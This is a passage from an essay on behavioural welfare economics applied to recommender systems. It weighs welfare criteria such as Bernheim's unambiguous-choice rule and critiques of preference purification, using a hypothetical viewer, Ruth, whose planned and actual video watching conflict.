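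Their second test used GroupLens' *MovieLens 32M* (2024), a set of 32 million ratings of 87,585 films by 200,948 users of a film recommendation site. GroupLens collected the ratings between 1995 and 2023 and included only people who had rated at least 20 films. The data don't include which films the site recommended or which recommendations people turned down, so Anwar and colleagues had to simulate both.

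They drew a sample of users and films and treated 25 of each user's ratings as 25 occasions on which she chose a film. If the film was outside the sample, they counted it as an outside option. For each occasion, they worked out what a recommender based on earlier ratings would have shown her. They then estimated how tempting each film was to her and how much weight she gave to enrichment. From these estimates, they simulated 50 further choices under three recommenders. In the simulations, their own rule gave users more enrichment than ranking films by ratings or by clicks.

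This result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The simulated users behaved exactly as the model predicts, and the researchers treated the estimated values as the users' true values. They had already proved that their rule is optimal when the platform knows the true values, so it was almost certain to perform best. The outside options were also other films, and the dates in the data show when people rated films, which may not be when they watched them. More generally, according to *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025), Rossetti and colleagues showed in 2016 that tests on stored data may disagree with users' own assessments of the recommendations.

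To use the rule on a real platform, designers would need to know how enriching people's alternatives are, and Anwar and colleagues propose asking users for an average. They also assume that an alternative's attractiveness is unrelated to how enriching it is. But in their own examples the two seem related, since gambling is attractive but bad for the user, while revision is unattractive but good for her. She would choose gambling over a video with a choice score of 5, but she would choose that video over revision, so it would displace only the good alternative. An estimate that treats all alternatives as equally enriching would therefore overstate how good the video is for her.

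The model assumes that people give enrichment more weight in their ratings than in their choices. For MovieLens, Anwar and colleagues go further and assume that ratings reflect enrichment alone. They reason that the site exists mainly to collect ratings and doesn't show films, so temptation shouldn't affect what people enter there. This makes a film's immediate pull less likely to inflate its score, but the score may still not measure what is good for the viewer, because she may also rate a film highly out of respect for its director or to get similar recommendations.

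The objective here gives no weight to temptation, just as Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives none to system 1's pleasure. If temptation also counted as pleasure in the gambling example, *MythBusters* would remain a better choice than the cat video unless each point of temptation were worth more than 1.5 points of enrichment. There is less reason to count temptation than system 1's pleasure, because temptation measures how strongly something attracts the user beforehand, and a gambler may feel drawn to a game he no longer enjoys.

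Anwar and colleagues leave open whether enrichment means stated preferences, long-term benefits or something else that users value. Ruth's plan at noon differed from her judgment the next morning, so these definitions could lead to different recommendations for her. Anwar and colleagues deny that their recommender is really paternalistic, since any recommender has to serve one of a user's two selves. They suggest letting users choose at the start between it and one that maximises engagement, and they believe users would always choose theirs because it better serves the self making the choice. That may be true, but a user choosing at eleven at night, halfway through a video, might well choose the one that maximises engagement.

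## Rules for deciding which of a person's conflicting choices count

Ruth might choose one recommender at noon and another at eleven at night, so even if she is allowed to choose, someone must still decide which choice counts. A welfare criterion is a general rule for deciding this. Five such rules give different answers about the evening when she planned to watch for 30 minutes, watched for 120, and said the next morning that 60 would have been right.

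### Five verdicts on one evening

The long-run criterion uses the preferences Ruth had before temptation was present, so the best viewing time for her evening is 30 minutes. The in-the-moment criterion uses what she chose while watching, which was 120 minutes. Retrospective judgement uses her verdict the next morning, which was 60 minutes.

A compromise between the planner and the watcher needs more assumptions. Suppose each of them loses something when the length *m* differs from her own ideal, and the loss grows with the square of the difference, so that being 60 minutes out is four times as bad as being 30 minutes out. Giving them equal weight means choosing *m* to minimise

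(*m* − 30)² + (*m* − 120)².

The slope of this sum is 2(*m* − 30) + 2(*m* − 120), which is zero when *m* is 75. If the planner has a weight of *w* and the watcher 1 − *w*, the answer is 30*w* + 120(1 − *w*). A weight of two-thirds on the planner would give 60, the same as the morning verdict, but we can't infer *w* from Ruth's choices. If each loss were the size of the difference rather than its square, every length from 30 to 120 would have a total loss of 90, and the rule would not determine a single answer.

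The unambiguous-choice criterion ranks one option above another only when no relevant choice contradicts the ranking, so it needs no weights. For Ruth, it rules out any length under 30 minutes or over 120, and it doesn't rank the lengths in between.

| Criterion | Standard | Best length | Choices overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | Her plan at noon | 30 | Night |
| In-the-moment | Her choice while watching | 120 | Noon |
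| Equal weighting, squared losses | Noon and night together | 75 | Noon and night |
| Retrospective judgement | Her verdict next morning | 60 | Noon and night |
| Unambiguous choice | Every relevant choice | Anything from 30 to 120 | None |

A criterion overrules a choice when it ranks something else that was available above what she chose.

### Ranking only what no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed the unambiguous-choice criterion as a replacement for revealed preference when people's choices conflict. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, sets out the definition. A choice situation is a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of available options and *d* is a feature of the setting that may affect what a person picks but isn't part of what she gets, such as the time at which she decides. *C*(*X*, *d*) is what she picks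 in that situation. *G* is the collection of situations in which her choices count as a guide to her good. Then *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, if

for every (*X*, *d*) in *G* where *X* contains both *x* and *y*, *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*).

In other words, she never picks *y* when she could have had *x*.

Suppose Ruth's ideal length is 30 minutes at noon and 120 at night, and that at each time she likes a length less the further it is from her ideal. She would then pick 30 minutes over 20 at both times, so 30 P\* 20. By the same reasoning, 120 P\* 150. Between 45 and 90, she would pick 45 at noon and 90 at night, so P\* ranks neither above the other. A length of 20 minutes is ruled out because some other length beats it, but not every length from 30 to 120 does. At noon Ruth would pick 20 minutes over 90, so P\* doesn't rank 90 above 20.

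Bernheim (2016) argues for this rule by setting three requirements for a welfare criterion. Its rankings must not be circular, as they would be if it ranked apples above pears, pears above bananas and bananas above apples. It must rank *x* above *y* if the person never picks *y* when *x* is available. And it must not overrule any choice in *G*, because anyone with grounds for calling that choice a mistake should already have removed it from *G*.

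P\* is the only rule that meets all three requirements, and most of the proof is short. If a rule meets them and ranks *x* above *y*, then Ruth never picked *y* in any relevant situation where *x* was available, because the rule would then be overruling her, which the requirements forbid. Therefore *x* P\* *y*. Conversely, whenever *x* P\* *y*, the second requirement makes the rule rank *x* above *y*. The rule is therefore the same as P\*.

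Someone who favours the 75-minute compromise can reject the ban on overruling. A parent who divides an evening between two children's favourite games doesn't think either child chose wrongly. Similarly, one might give Ruth 75 minutes because her choices at noon and at night both count, without calling either a mistake. Bernheim's argument excludes this view because he treats any choice that could be improved on as a mistake.

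A more practical difficulty is that P\* gives no ranking in the cases that started the dispute. In the earlier example of the video and the early night, P\* ranks sleep higher if the video is worth less than 4.8, and the video higher if it is worth more than 8. It ranks neither option above the other if the video is worth between 4.8 and 8, the range in which a video can make her break her plan.

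The range also grows with temptation. If a more tempting feed raised Ruth's choice at night from 120 to 150 minutes but left her noon plan at 30, P\* would no longer rule out 150. A platform judged by this criterion alone could therefore justify longer evening use by making its feed harder to resist.

The same ambiguity appears when choices are valued in money. Bernheim gives the example of a man whose lowest selling price for two football tickets ranges from $50 to $60 depending on the setting, so using them himself is worth somewhere in that range to him. In the phone experiment, the researchers valued the loss from 24.3 unwanted minutes a day at about 22 cents, judged by people's plans. Judged by people's choices in the moment, a limit that removed those minutes would take away something they wanted. The researchers didn't calculate this loss, but their model implies that people holding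 their phones valued the last of those minutes at almost nothing and the first at $1.09 an hour, so losing all of them would also cost about 22 cents. If both kinds of choice count, the limit is worth anything from minus 22 cents to plus 22 cents a day, so P\* can't establish whether it helps.

Conflicting choices don't always make the answer this vague. Bernheim describes a study he did with Fradkin and Popov of default contribution rates in American pension plans. Workers behaved as if changing the rate would cost them a great deal, and whether to count that cost depends on which choices are relevant. But only workers who changed the rate incurred the cost, and their costs were much lower on average than those of workers who kept the default. The best default was therefore nearly the same whether the analysis counted the cost in full or heavily discounted it. Something similar might hold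 for parts of a recommender. Ruth may prefer a feed without clickbait both at noon and at night, even though her preferences about how long to spend on it differ between the two.

### What it takes to exclude a choice

Removing situations from *G* can only add rankings, because fewer choices remain to contradict them. Suppose Ruth chooses 30 minutes of viewing at noon, but watches for 90 on nights when she has to tap for the next video and 120 on nights when it starts by itself. If all three choices count, the range is 30 to 120 minutes. If a designer can show that her choices on autoplay nights are mistakes, the range narrows to 30 to 90. Removing every night leaves only 30, the result under the long-run criterion, while removing noon instead leaves 90 to 120. Anyone who adopts the long-run criterion has in effect excluded the nights and should be able to justify doing so.

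Bernheim proposes a two-part test for when a choice is a mistake. The person must have misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information she had. There must also be another available option that she would pick in a setting where she understood. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she misremembers and takes the yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas. Her choice is a mistake if she would take the red box after a second look, but not if she would still choose the pears.

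A video app could run a version of this test. At eleven o'clock it asks Ruth how long she has been watching. She says 40 minutes, and the app tells her it has been 90. If she then stops, her decision to keep watching rested on a misunderstanding. If she carries on, or if her estimate was correct, the test gives no reason to exclude her choice. The app needs to ask before it corrects her, because if it only displayed a clock and Ruth stopped, she might have already known how long she had been watching and stopped because the clock made her think about the next morning.

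Bernheim criticises a study of sales tax on similar grounds. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when the shelf price included the tax than when it was added at the till. They treated purchases made when the shelf price left out the tax as mistakes. But their survey found that shoppers knew about the tax, and people may buy less simply because the label makes them think about paying the government. The conflict between the shoppers' choices doesn't establish that either choice was a mistake.

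Bernheim's work with Ambuehl and Lusardi on financial education suggests better grounds for excluding choices. An investment of $10 that grows by 6 percent a day for 15 days pays about $24. Suppose someone would pay different amounts for that investment and for a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. If that person also fails a test on compound interest, this is a reason to exclude their choices about the investment, but not their choices about the plain promise.

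Evidence of this kind about one choice doesn't apply to others. If Ruth lost track of time on Tuesday, that is no reason to disregard her choice to keep watching on Wednesday, when she could see the clock. Bernheim would exclude choices that drug cues trigger, but he denies that addiction justifies favoring the earlier plan whenever people change their minds.

The test can also count against a choice made in advance. Suppose Ruth declines a lock on the app at noon because she is sure she will go to bed on time, although she has stayed up late most nights recently. If she would accept the lock after looking at that record, declining it was a mistake. But if she doesn't know at noon how tired she will be that evening, that is not a mistake, because the information isn't available to her yet.

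Present bias alone doesn't meet the test, because it needn't involve a false belief. At eleven at night Ruth may know what time it is, what the next video is like and how she will feel tomorrow, and still watch it because a β below 1 reduces the weight she gives to tomorrow. Anyone who wants to exclude her night-time choices because of present bias needs a different argument.

### Arguments for the planner, and replies

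Bernheim rejects the long-run criterion as a general rule, but he lists several arguments economists have made for it. One is that the planner is calm, since at noon Ruth has no video in front of her to trigger the lapse. An opponent can reply that this distance is a handicap, because people think about a pleasure too abstractly to appreciate it properly until they have it. A planner may also overvalue virtue, like someone who fills the week with serious documentaries and then can't face any of them.

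However, Ruth has watched videos on hundreds of nights and remembers many of them. At noon she doesn't know what mood she'll be in that night, but she could allow for that by planning to watch for 30 minutes, or an hour if the day goes badly. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because she may routinely forget how much she needs to relax after work.

A stronger argument is that the planner treats all later periods alike. At noon, β discounts the pleasure of tonight's video and tomorrow's tiredness equally, while at night it discounts only the tiredness. This makes the planner impartial, but she could still be wrong about both the pleasure and the tiredness, since she feels neither at noon.

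Some economists also favour the choice that a person endorses at most points in time. On Sunday, on Monday and at noon on Tuesday, Ruth wants the same thing for Tuesday night, and she changes her mind only that night. Bernheim replies that the result depends on what one counts. Counting dates favours her plan, but counting the occasions on which she actually faces the decision may favour her choice at night, since she decides with a video in front of her every evening and may seldom make a plan. The majority may also be wrong, for instance if someone understands her options only when they are presented in one unusual way.

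The planner also makes the commitments. When Ruth locks the app at noon so that she can't use it at night, she seems to be making a considered judgement about which of her choices should prevail. Bernheim points out that she must make any such judgement at noon or earlier, before the video is available. It is therefore another choice made in advance, and it can't settle impartially whether choices made in advance are better than those made in the moment. Choosing who should make that choice would raise the same question.

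A defender can answer that most people offered limits in the phone experiment still had one in the last three weeks, when they already knew what being cut off felt like. This is good evidence against the charge that planners don't know what they are giving up. It doesn't answer Bernheim's objection, because new limits didn't take effect until the next day, so people were still choosing in advance whenever they set or changed one.

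A further objection is that calling β a bias presupposes that a person's real preferences are the ones without it, which are the planner's. Bernheim shows that the same formula also fits someone who makes the opposite error. Suppose Ruth's real preferences reduce the value of a benefit by 40 percent for each day of delay, and her error is to give too much weight to anything more than a day away. On Monday, the video on Tuesday night is really worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to her, and the sleep on Wednesday is worth 0.36 × 8 = 2.88, so she should plan to watch. But she overrates the sleep at 4.8 and plans an early night. On Tuesday night she correctly compares 5 with 4.8 and watches. She behaves as she did before, but her mistake is now the plan she made on Monday.

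Defenders can fairly say that somebody also has to choose the in-the-moment criterion, so the objection applies to every rule that favours choices made at one time over choices made at another. Bernheim agrees, and would count both choices unless independent evidence shows a problem with one of them.

In some cases, his framework gives an answer close to the planner's. Under the quasi-hyperbolic model, a person choosing in stages may turn down an option that gives her more at every date because she expects her later self to trade it for something worse. Bernheim and Rangel therefore consider excluding staged choices from *G* and keeping only those that settle everything at once. Bernheim reports that the best plan for spending a fixed budget over time is then whatever the person would choose at the first moment. If that moment is short, the result is close to the long-run criterion's.

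This happens because a person can't go back and change what she consumed in the first period. She can choose between options that differ in that period only at the start, so no later choice can contradict the first one. The planner's choice therefore stands, but that is hardly evidence that she is wiser than her later selves. Ruth's options differ only in the evening, so her choice at night can still contradict her plan, and the range stays at 30 to 120.

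### The morning after

Bernheim also uses hindsight to question the long-run criterion. He notes that, according to popular wisdom, people on their deathbeds regret having worked too much, never too little. But hindsight can also support the planner's view. In the phone experiment, most people who looked back on the previous three weeks thought they had used their phones too much.

In the morning, Ruth knows how the videos turned out and how tired she is, which she didn't know at noon or at night. But Bernheim objects that relying on regret arbitrarily favours the later point of view over the earlier one, and there is also no obvious last point of view. He asks elsewhere whether to judge a 25-year-old's life as she sees it at 25 or as she will see it at 50. Ruth's verdict on Wednesday morning may differ from her verdict a month later, when she has forgotten the tiredness and still quotes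 the jokes. Adding her morning verdict to P\* as if it were another choice wouldn't help, because 60 is already within the range that P\* leaves open.

Knowing the outcome can make a good decision look bad. Suppose that after 60 minutes, the next hour is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to Ruth, including the lost sleep. It is worth 1 on average, so she is right to continue. If the hour is dull, she will say she should have stopped at 60 minutes, and if it is good, she will say she was right to stay for 120. Each judgment is correct about that evening, so hindsight helps rank outcomes that have already happened. But a recommender has to act before anyone knows how the hour will turn out, so it would need her judgments from both good and bad nights, in the proportions in which they occur.

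Ruth's verdict on the evening may also rest on a faulty memory. She may remember the tedious last half-hour and forget that she laughed through the first. The app's history could remind her what she watched. If she changed her verdict after seeing the list, then Bernheim's test for mistaken choices, extended to verdicts, would imply that the original rested on a misunderstanding. But the history can't show her how much she enjoyed each video. A designer could ask her during the evening instead, but adding up those answers would mean judging her life by moment-by-moment pleasure rather than by her own verdict.

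A report from memory isn't necessarily less reliable than one given at the time. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with Andreoni, very few people rated their present happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but such ratings were common for earlier times. Bernheim takes this to mean that people will admit to having been sad but not to being sad now. If so, Ruth may report a miserable evening more honestly the next day than during it. But people who remember the past as worse than it was would give the same answers.

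By morning, the pleasure Ruth would have given up by stopping earlier is in the past, but she is still tired. Suppose the video was worth 9 to her and the sleep 8, so she planned at noon to watch it and did. If she now gives last night's pleasure only 60 percent of its weight, she compares 5.4 with 8 and wishes she had gone to bed, even though she chose the video both in advance and at the time. Her choices can't show how much weight she gives the past, because nobody can choose what has already happened. Bernheim thinks that economists who assume people give the past no weight are making an arbitrary and probably false assumption, because people value their past experiences.

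Ruth may also leave out the effort of resisting. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, reading the book was worth 8 to her when the feed was out of reach but only 4 when she had to resist it, and the feed was worth 5. If she compares the 8 with the 5 the next morning, she will think she chose badly, although resisting would have left her with only 4.

Ruth's regret can still be useful evidence if she gives her reason. In Bernheim's example, Norma opens the yellow box and either wishes she had picked the red one or says she forgot that the yellow box held pears. The wish could reflect only a change of view, but forgetting what the box held is a mistake. Similarly, if Ruth says "I should have gone to bed", she may only be tired, but "I thought it was ten o'clock" gives a designer some reason to exclude that night's choice from *G*.

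## Whether people have true preferences beneath their mistakes

Even on nights when Ruth knew exactly how late it was, she wanted 120 minutes of video, though she had wanted only 30 when asked at noon. Preference purification tries to replace these two answers with one. It treats an observed choice as the result of a true preference and an error, estimates and removes the error, and uses what remains as the welfare criterion. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that there may be no true preference to recover. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem raises a different problem, which is that behaviour alone could not identify Ruth's preferences even if they were definite.

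### Taking the error out

In 2001 the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker developed a numerical method for a professional who must decide for someone else, such as a doctor with an unconscious patient. Suppose the patient once answered survey questions about risky treatments, but his answers were inconsistent. The doctor fits those answers to a model in which people distort probabilities and mind losses more than they like equal gains. She then sets both tendencies to neutral values and chooses the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model.

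For Ruth, the equivalent is to estimate a β of 0.6 and reset it to 1. Sleep is then worth 8 and the video 5, so the purified Ruth goes to bed. The long-run criterion gives the same answer, but purification also implies that she really preferred going to bed all along. Infante and colleagues object that such estimates only show that people choose *as if* they had made an error. For example, survey respondents who seem to distort a probability of 1 percent have just read that it is 1 percent. Similarly, Ruth chooses as if tomorrow's sleep were worth 40 percent less, but that doesn't show that she meant to give it full weight and miscalculated.

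Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on purified preferences in *Nudge* (2008), their book about steering people's choices without removing any options. They say their policies make people better off "as judged by themselves". In their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent, and the director must decide what to display at the front. She can't learn what customers judge best from their choices, because those choices depend on the display. Thaler and Sunstein appeal to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. But this helps the director only if those ideal choices wouldn't also depend on the display. A recommender's designer has the same problem whenever an item's position affects whether people click on it.

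### A rational agent inside a psychological shell

The argument against purification can be set out in six steps.

1. Purified preferences can guide a planner only if they stay the same when irrelevant features of the setting change.
2. They are the person's own judgements, so no outside fact about her health or income guarantees that they are consistent.
3. Purification therefore assumes that she could reason her way to complete and consistent preferences if psychological faults didn't get in the way.
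4. The best psychological explanations of context-dependent choice make no use of such an ability.
5. Even faultless reasoning may leave two options unranked.
6. So a choice that changes with the setting need not be a mistake, and there is no general reason to expect purified preferences to exist.

Infante and colleagues say that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They accept that some choices are mistakes by any standard. A customer who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for the same electricity has paid too much, and so has a viewer who rents a film that her subscription already includes. Most choices have no such outside standard. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but we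 can't tell from it whether the first price is too high or the second too low.

Psychologists can explain many of these shifts by changes in attention. Suppose Ruth scores videos by how amusing and how useful they are. A comedy clip scores 8 for amusement and 2 for usefulness, and a lecture scores 3 and 6. On the home feed, bright thumbnails draw her attention to amusement, so she gives it a weight of 0.7 and usefulness 0.3. On a page of saved courses, the weights are reversed.

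| Setting | Weight on amusement | Comedy clip | Lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home feed | 0.7 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Saved courses | 0.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

She chooses the clip whenever amusement has a weight above 4/9, so anyone who wants to purify her choices must say what amusement's true weight is. But the two weights in the table already explain everything she does, and calling one of them correct, or preferring their average, adds nothing to that explanation.

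One might identify the inner agent with system 2, the slow, reflective system whose preferences Kleinberg and colleagues treat as the user's actual ones. Infante and colleagues reply that slow reasoning evolved later than fast, automatic reasoning and may mostly assist when the fast kind runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason for such a system to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

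"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" uses an imagined cafeteria customer, Joe, to show that perfect reasoning might not reveal a true preference. Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever is at the front. If these facts and everything he values don't settle which is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following that pull. If rationality required him to rank the two anyway, he would have to invent a ranking, and the cafeteria director would learn nothing about Joe from it.

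Joe might instead reconcile his choices by reflecting on them, as the statistician Leonard Savage once did with his own. Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Together, these choices violated his own axioms of rational choice. He decided that both depended on whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues do not object to this, but they point out that he used a third inclination to overturn one of the first two. A different line of reflection might have overturned the other. Ruth could settle her evenings in the same way at a monthly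 review, but the policy she reached, though one she can live with, may be one she did not have before.

### Endorsing the lapse

Thaler and Sunstein's phrase can also be read without a hypothetical reasoner, as referring to preferences that people acknowledge even while failing to act on them. Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from his dinner guests, who had been eating them too fast, and they thanked him. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, accepts that these guests wanted the nudge but doubts that many of the people Thaler and Sunstein hope to help are like the guests.

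His test case is Jane, who is overweight, knows what dieticians advise and usually picks the cake. If a questionnaire asks her why, she might say that she always resolves not to but can't resist, in which case she is like the dinner guests. Or she might say that she has resolved not to eat cake often, takes it when she is in the mood, and doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions. If she says this calmly, with no cake in sight, nobody can claim that eating cake goes against her own judgement, even if an observer thinks she is making excuses for a weak will. Ruth might likewise say that she plans early nights and is glad not to keep to all of them.

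Sugden conjectured, from casual experience and general scientific knowledge of tendencies such as procrastination and self-deception, that people would not often explain such behaviour as a failure of self-control. Some evidence on everyday desires supports him. *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* (Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Delaney and Lades in which 142 people reported 2,059 desires from the previous day. Of these desires, 69 percent conflicted with a goal. People did not try to resist 44 percent of the conflicting desires, and tried but failed to resist about 20 percent. But social media use was among the most common failures. In the phone experiment, more than half of the participants said they used their phones too much, and most of those offered limits kept them. Jane's attitude may be rarer among heavy phone users than among people who eat cake.

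Grubiak, Sugden and colleagues also asked 240 British adults how well they recognised themselves in 32 statements. Half the statements favoured self-control, such as "I ought to limit my screen time", and half favoured spontaneity, such as "I wish I felt less bad about lazing around". Respondents identified with the two kinds about equally often and equally strongly. Most thought it important to make long-term plans and stick to them, but also saw no harm in occasionally taking a small pleasure instead.

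The survey also tested whether such judgements depend on what people have just been thinking about. Half of the respondents first recalled a meal they had enjoyed, and half recalled an effort that had been good for their health. Overall, this made no significant difference to their answers. This is some evidence against the idea that people's views of their own lapses change whenever their attention shifts, though recalling a good meal is a weaker influence than a dessert trolley beside the table. The sample was not representative, and most of the questions concerned food and exercise.

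### What Hausman and Thoma try to keep

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose 2012 book gave preference purification its name, thinks it needs no inner agent. In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions the charges that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence for claims about them. He also questions the view that policy should help people choose instead of trying to satisfy their purified preferences. He treats preferences as evidence about a person's wellbeing, not as what constitutes it, so he thinks an analyst need not reconstruct a complete ranking. In his example, a version of Joe cares in general about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman infers that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do.

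Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *'On the Econ within'* that Joe also values small pleasures and spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, if he had brought too little money for the cake, he would regret having to eat the fruit. To call the first regret his real view, Hausman must assume that Joe could weigh everything correctly and that he does so at the mirror. Asking Joe which setting shows his true self wouldn't help, because his answer might depend on where he was asked. Hausman also suggests testing people's preferences in unbiased settings, but it can be hard to say which settings are unbiased. For some pairs of options, for example, people choose one when offered both but put a higher price on the other when valuing them separately.

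The reply is strong if Joe's judgements change with the setting. If Ruth says at noon, the next morning and at eleven at night with a video playing that she would rather be asleep, Hausman's inference is reasonable and needs no theory of an inner agent. In *What I Really, Really Want*, the philosophers Engelen and Ivanković similarly say that someone who is committed to a healthier life but too sluggish to go for a run fails to satisfy a true preference. Commitment is a plausible sign of what matters to a person, but it doesn't settle Jane's case, because she may be committed to both her diet and her spontaneity.

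Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with much of the critique but rejects its conclusion. She asks whether purified preferences are supposed to exist in people's actual minds or only in those of idealised versions of them. If they exist in people's actual minds, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible for someone who is merely puzzled by a gamble. If they are hypothetical, they may not be the person's own in any useful sense. For example, someone who already knew everything would have no desire to read, but that is no reason to take books away from a curious person.

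Thoma's solution is to treat desires as more basic than preferences. People have desires about features of their options, such as taste, cost and health, and form an overall preference only when they need one. An option is better for someone if it better satisfies those desires. These desires may be too vague to settle every comparison, so different settings may lead a person to combine them in different ways, none of them mistaken. If someone chooses the same option in every setting, their desires probably favour it.

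On this reading, Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous-choice criterion survives the critique. It can leave 45 and 90 minutes unranked for Ruth because her desires don't settle the matter, whereas a purifier would keep looking for a hidden answer. This seems right for the comedy clip and the lecture. It is less convincing for a person whose wishes are definite at both noon and night, because she seems to want different things at different times rather than to be vague about what she wants. Thoma doesn't say which of those desires should count.

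Thoma also accepts that her approach permits some paternalism, since it allows an analyst to overrule a choice that rests on a mistake about how to get what the person wants. If respecting people means deferring to them even when they are wrong about what is good for them, she asks, why not defer when they are wrong about how to achieve it?

### Valuing opportunities

Sugden would rank only the sets of options people choose from, not the options themselves. Under his opportunity criterion, a person is better off if she keeps every option she had and gains at least one more. The criterion applies whatever she chooses and however inconsistently, so it can protect Joe even if he has no true preference. Sugden addresses his economics to citizens, who might accept that a wider choice is in their interests, rather than to a planner looking after them. People who know that their choices shift with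 the setting might still want others to respect those choices.

By this criterion, adding a search box or a feed in date order improves a recommender if everything else stays available, and deleting lawful videos from the catalogue makes it worse. But the criterion doesn't determine what a designer should put first. If Ruth can reach every video under either of two rankings, both give her the same options. If only the ten videos on her screen count as options, two different sets of ten can't be ranked, because neither contains all the videos in the other. Even if a video found in two seconds counts as a different option from the same video found after an hour of scrolling, moving one video up moves another down, so she gains one option and loses another.

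Under this criterion, adding a temptation also counts as a gain. The feed adds to Ruth's opportunities, even though in Gul and Pesendorfer's model she was worse off once it was available alongside her book. Offering her a lock at noon gives her one more option then, but using it leaves her with fewer at night. Whoever applies the criterion must decide whether to enlarge her options at noon or at night, which brings back the conflict between what she wants at each time.

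### The same gap in recommender research

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, make a related case against research on recommenders. Researchers usually say that a recommender estimates users' preferences and uses the estimates to find items that are good for those users. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this is an ethical justification as well as a technical description, because it judges recommenders by their effects on welfare and measures welfare by how far people get what they prefer. They consider the justification defective because, in their view, the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and so no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. They say researchers instead refer vaguely to economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

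They raise several connected challenges to the assumption that recommenders hold genuine information about preferences that matter for welfare, including self-fulfilling prediction and feedback loops. These turn the cafeteria problem into a problem about data. Suppose Ruth watches whichever video comes first 70 percent of the time and the second otherwise. If a recommender predicts that she likes quarrels, it puts a quarrel first and a cooking lesson second, and she chooses the quarrel 70 percent of the time. If it predicts that she likes cooking, it reverses the order and she chooses the cooking lesson 70 percent of the time, so either prediction appears correct. An engineer can expose the effect by shuffling the order, but the shuffled data would show Ruth choosing each video half the time, with no preference between them for the recommender to serve.

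A recommender can forecast clicks well without any theory of welfare, but defending it on that ground gives up the disputed claim that its forecasts identify what is good for users. To repair the justification, Khosrowi and Beck sketch an interdisciplinary research programme that would give recommenders coherent foundations in welfare theory. Researchers would have to determine which preferences count and why, and then whether a platform can learn about them from the behaviour it influences.

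*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a form of purification that could provide those foundations. It separates procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together). If purification appeals only to structural rationality, it doesn't need an inner agent who reasons perfectly. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone doesn't determine what Ruth should change, because she could make her plans and evenings fit together either by going to bed earlier or by planning to stay up.

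*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) also argues that ranking by revealed preference without a theory of welfare can reproduce and amplify people's biases. It proposes that when a suggestion may leave the user worse off, the system should make a safer one or none. This suits trips, because a user who hates the place has already made the journey. It is harder for a feed to suggest nothing, because it must fill the screen when Ruth opens it. The paper also defines welfare by net utility, so the feed's designers would still have to decide whether to use the utility she assigns to an extra video at noon or at night.

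### An objective without a true preference

Given this critique, a designer can't assume that true preferences lie behind every inconsistent choice. Some people may still have them, so the designer has to look for stable preferences case by case. Where Ruth's choices and judgements conflict even though she understands her options, she may have no true preference for the designer to discover.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment may need one home address for every job seeker, although some have two and others none. She assigns addresses by a sensible rule and doesn't claim to know where these people truly live. Similarly, a designer could enter 30 minutes as Ruth's target because the system needs a single number, without claiming that this is her true preference.

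The designer still needs reasons for choosing that number. They might say that Ruth set it herself, that she did so away from the feed, and that she can change it tomorrow. Critics can dispute each of these reasons, and evidence can help resolve some of the disputes, such as whether she understood what she was agreeing to. Suppose Ruth says that she stands by her late nights, as Jane stands by the cake. A designer who claimed to have found her true preference through purification would have to tell her that she is wrong about herself, whereas one who claimed only to be holding her to a plan can ask whether she still wants to be held to it.

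## What wellbeing is, and whose preferences count when they change

Even if a designer found one stable preference behind Ruth's conflicting evenings, whether satisfying it would be good for her would depend on what wellbeing is, and philosophers disagree about that. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted their answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division standard but argues for a more expansive one.

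### Three theories and two users

Frank and Helen are hypothetical users who pose problems for different theories of wellbeing. Frank watches clips of people falling off boats for three hours most evenings. He enjoys them, sleeps well and regrets nothing. Helen spends an hour every night reading about a distant war. She hates it but thinks she has a duty to follow the news.

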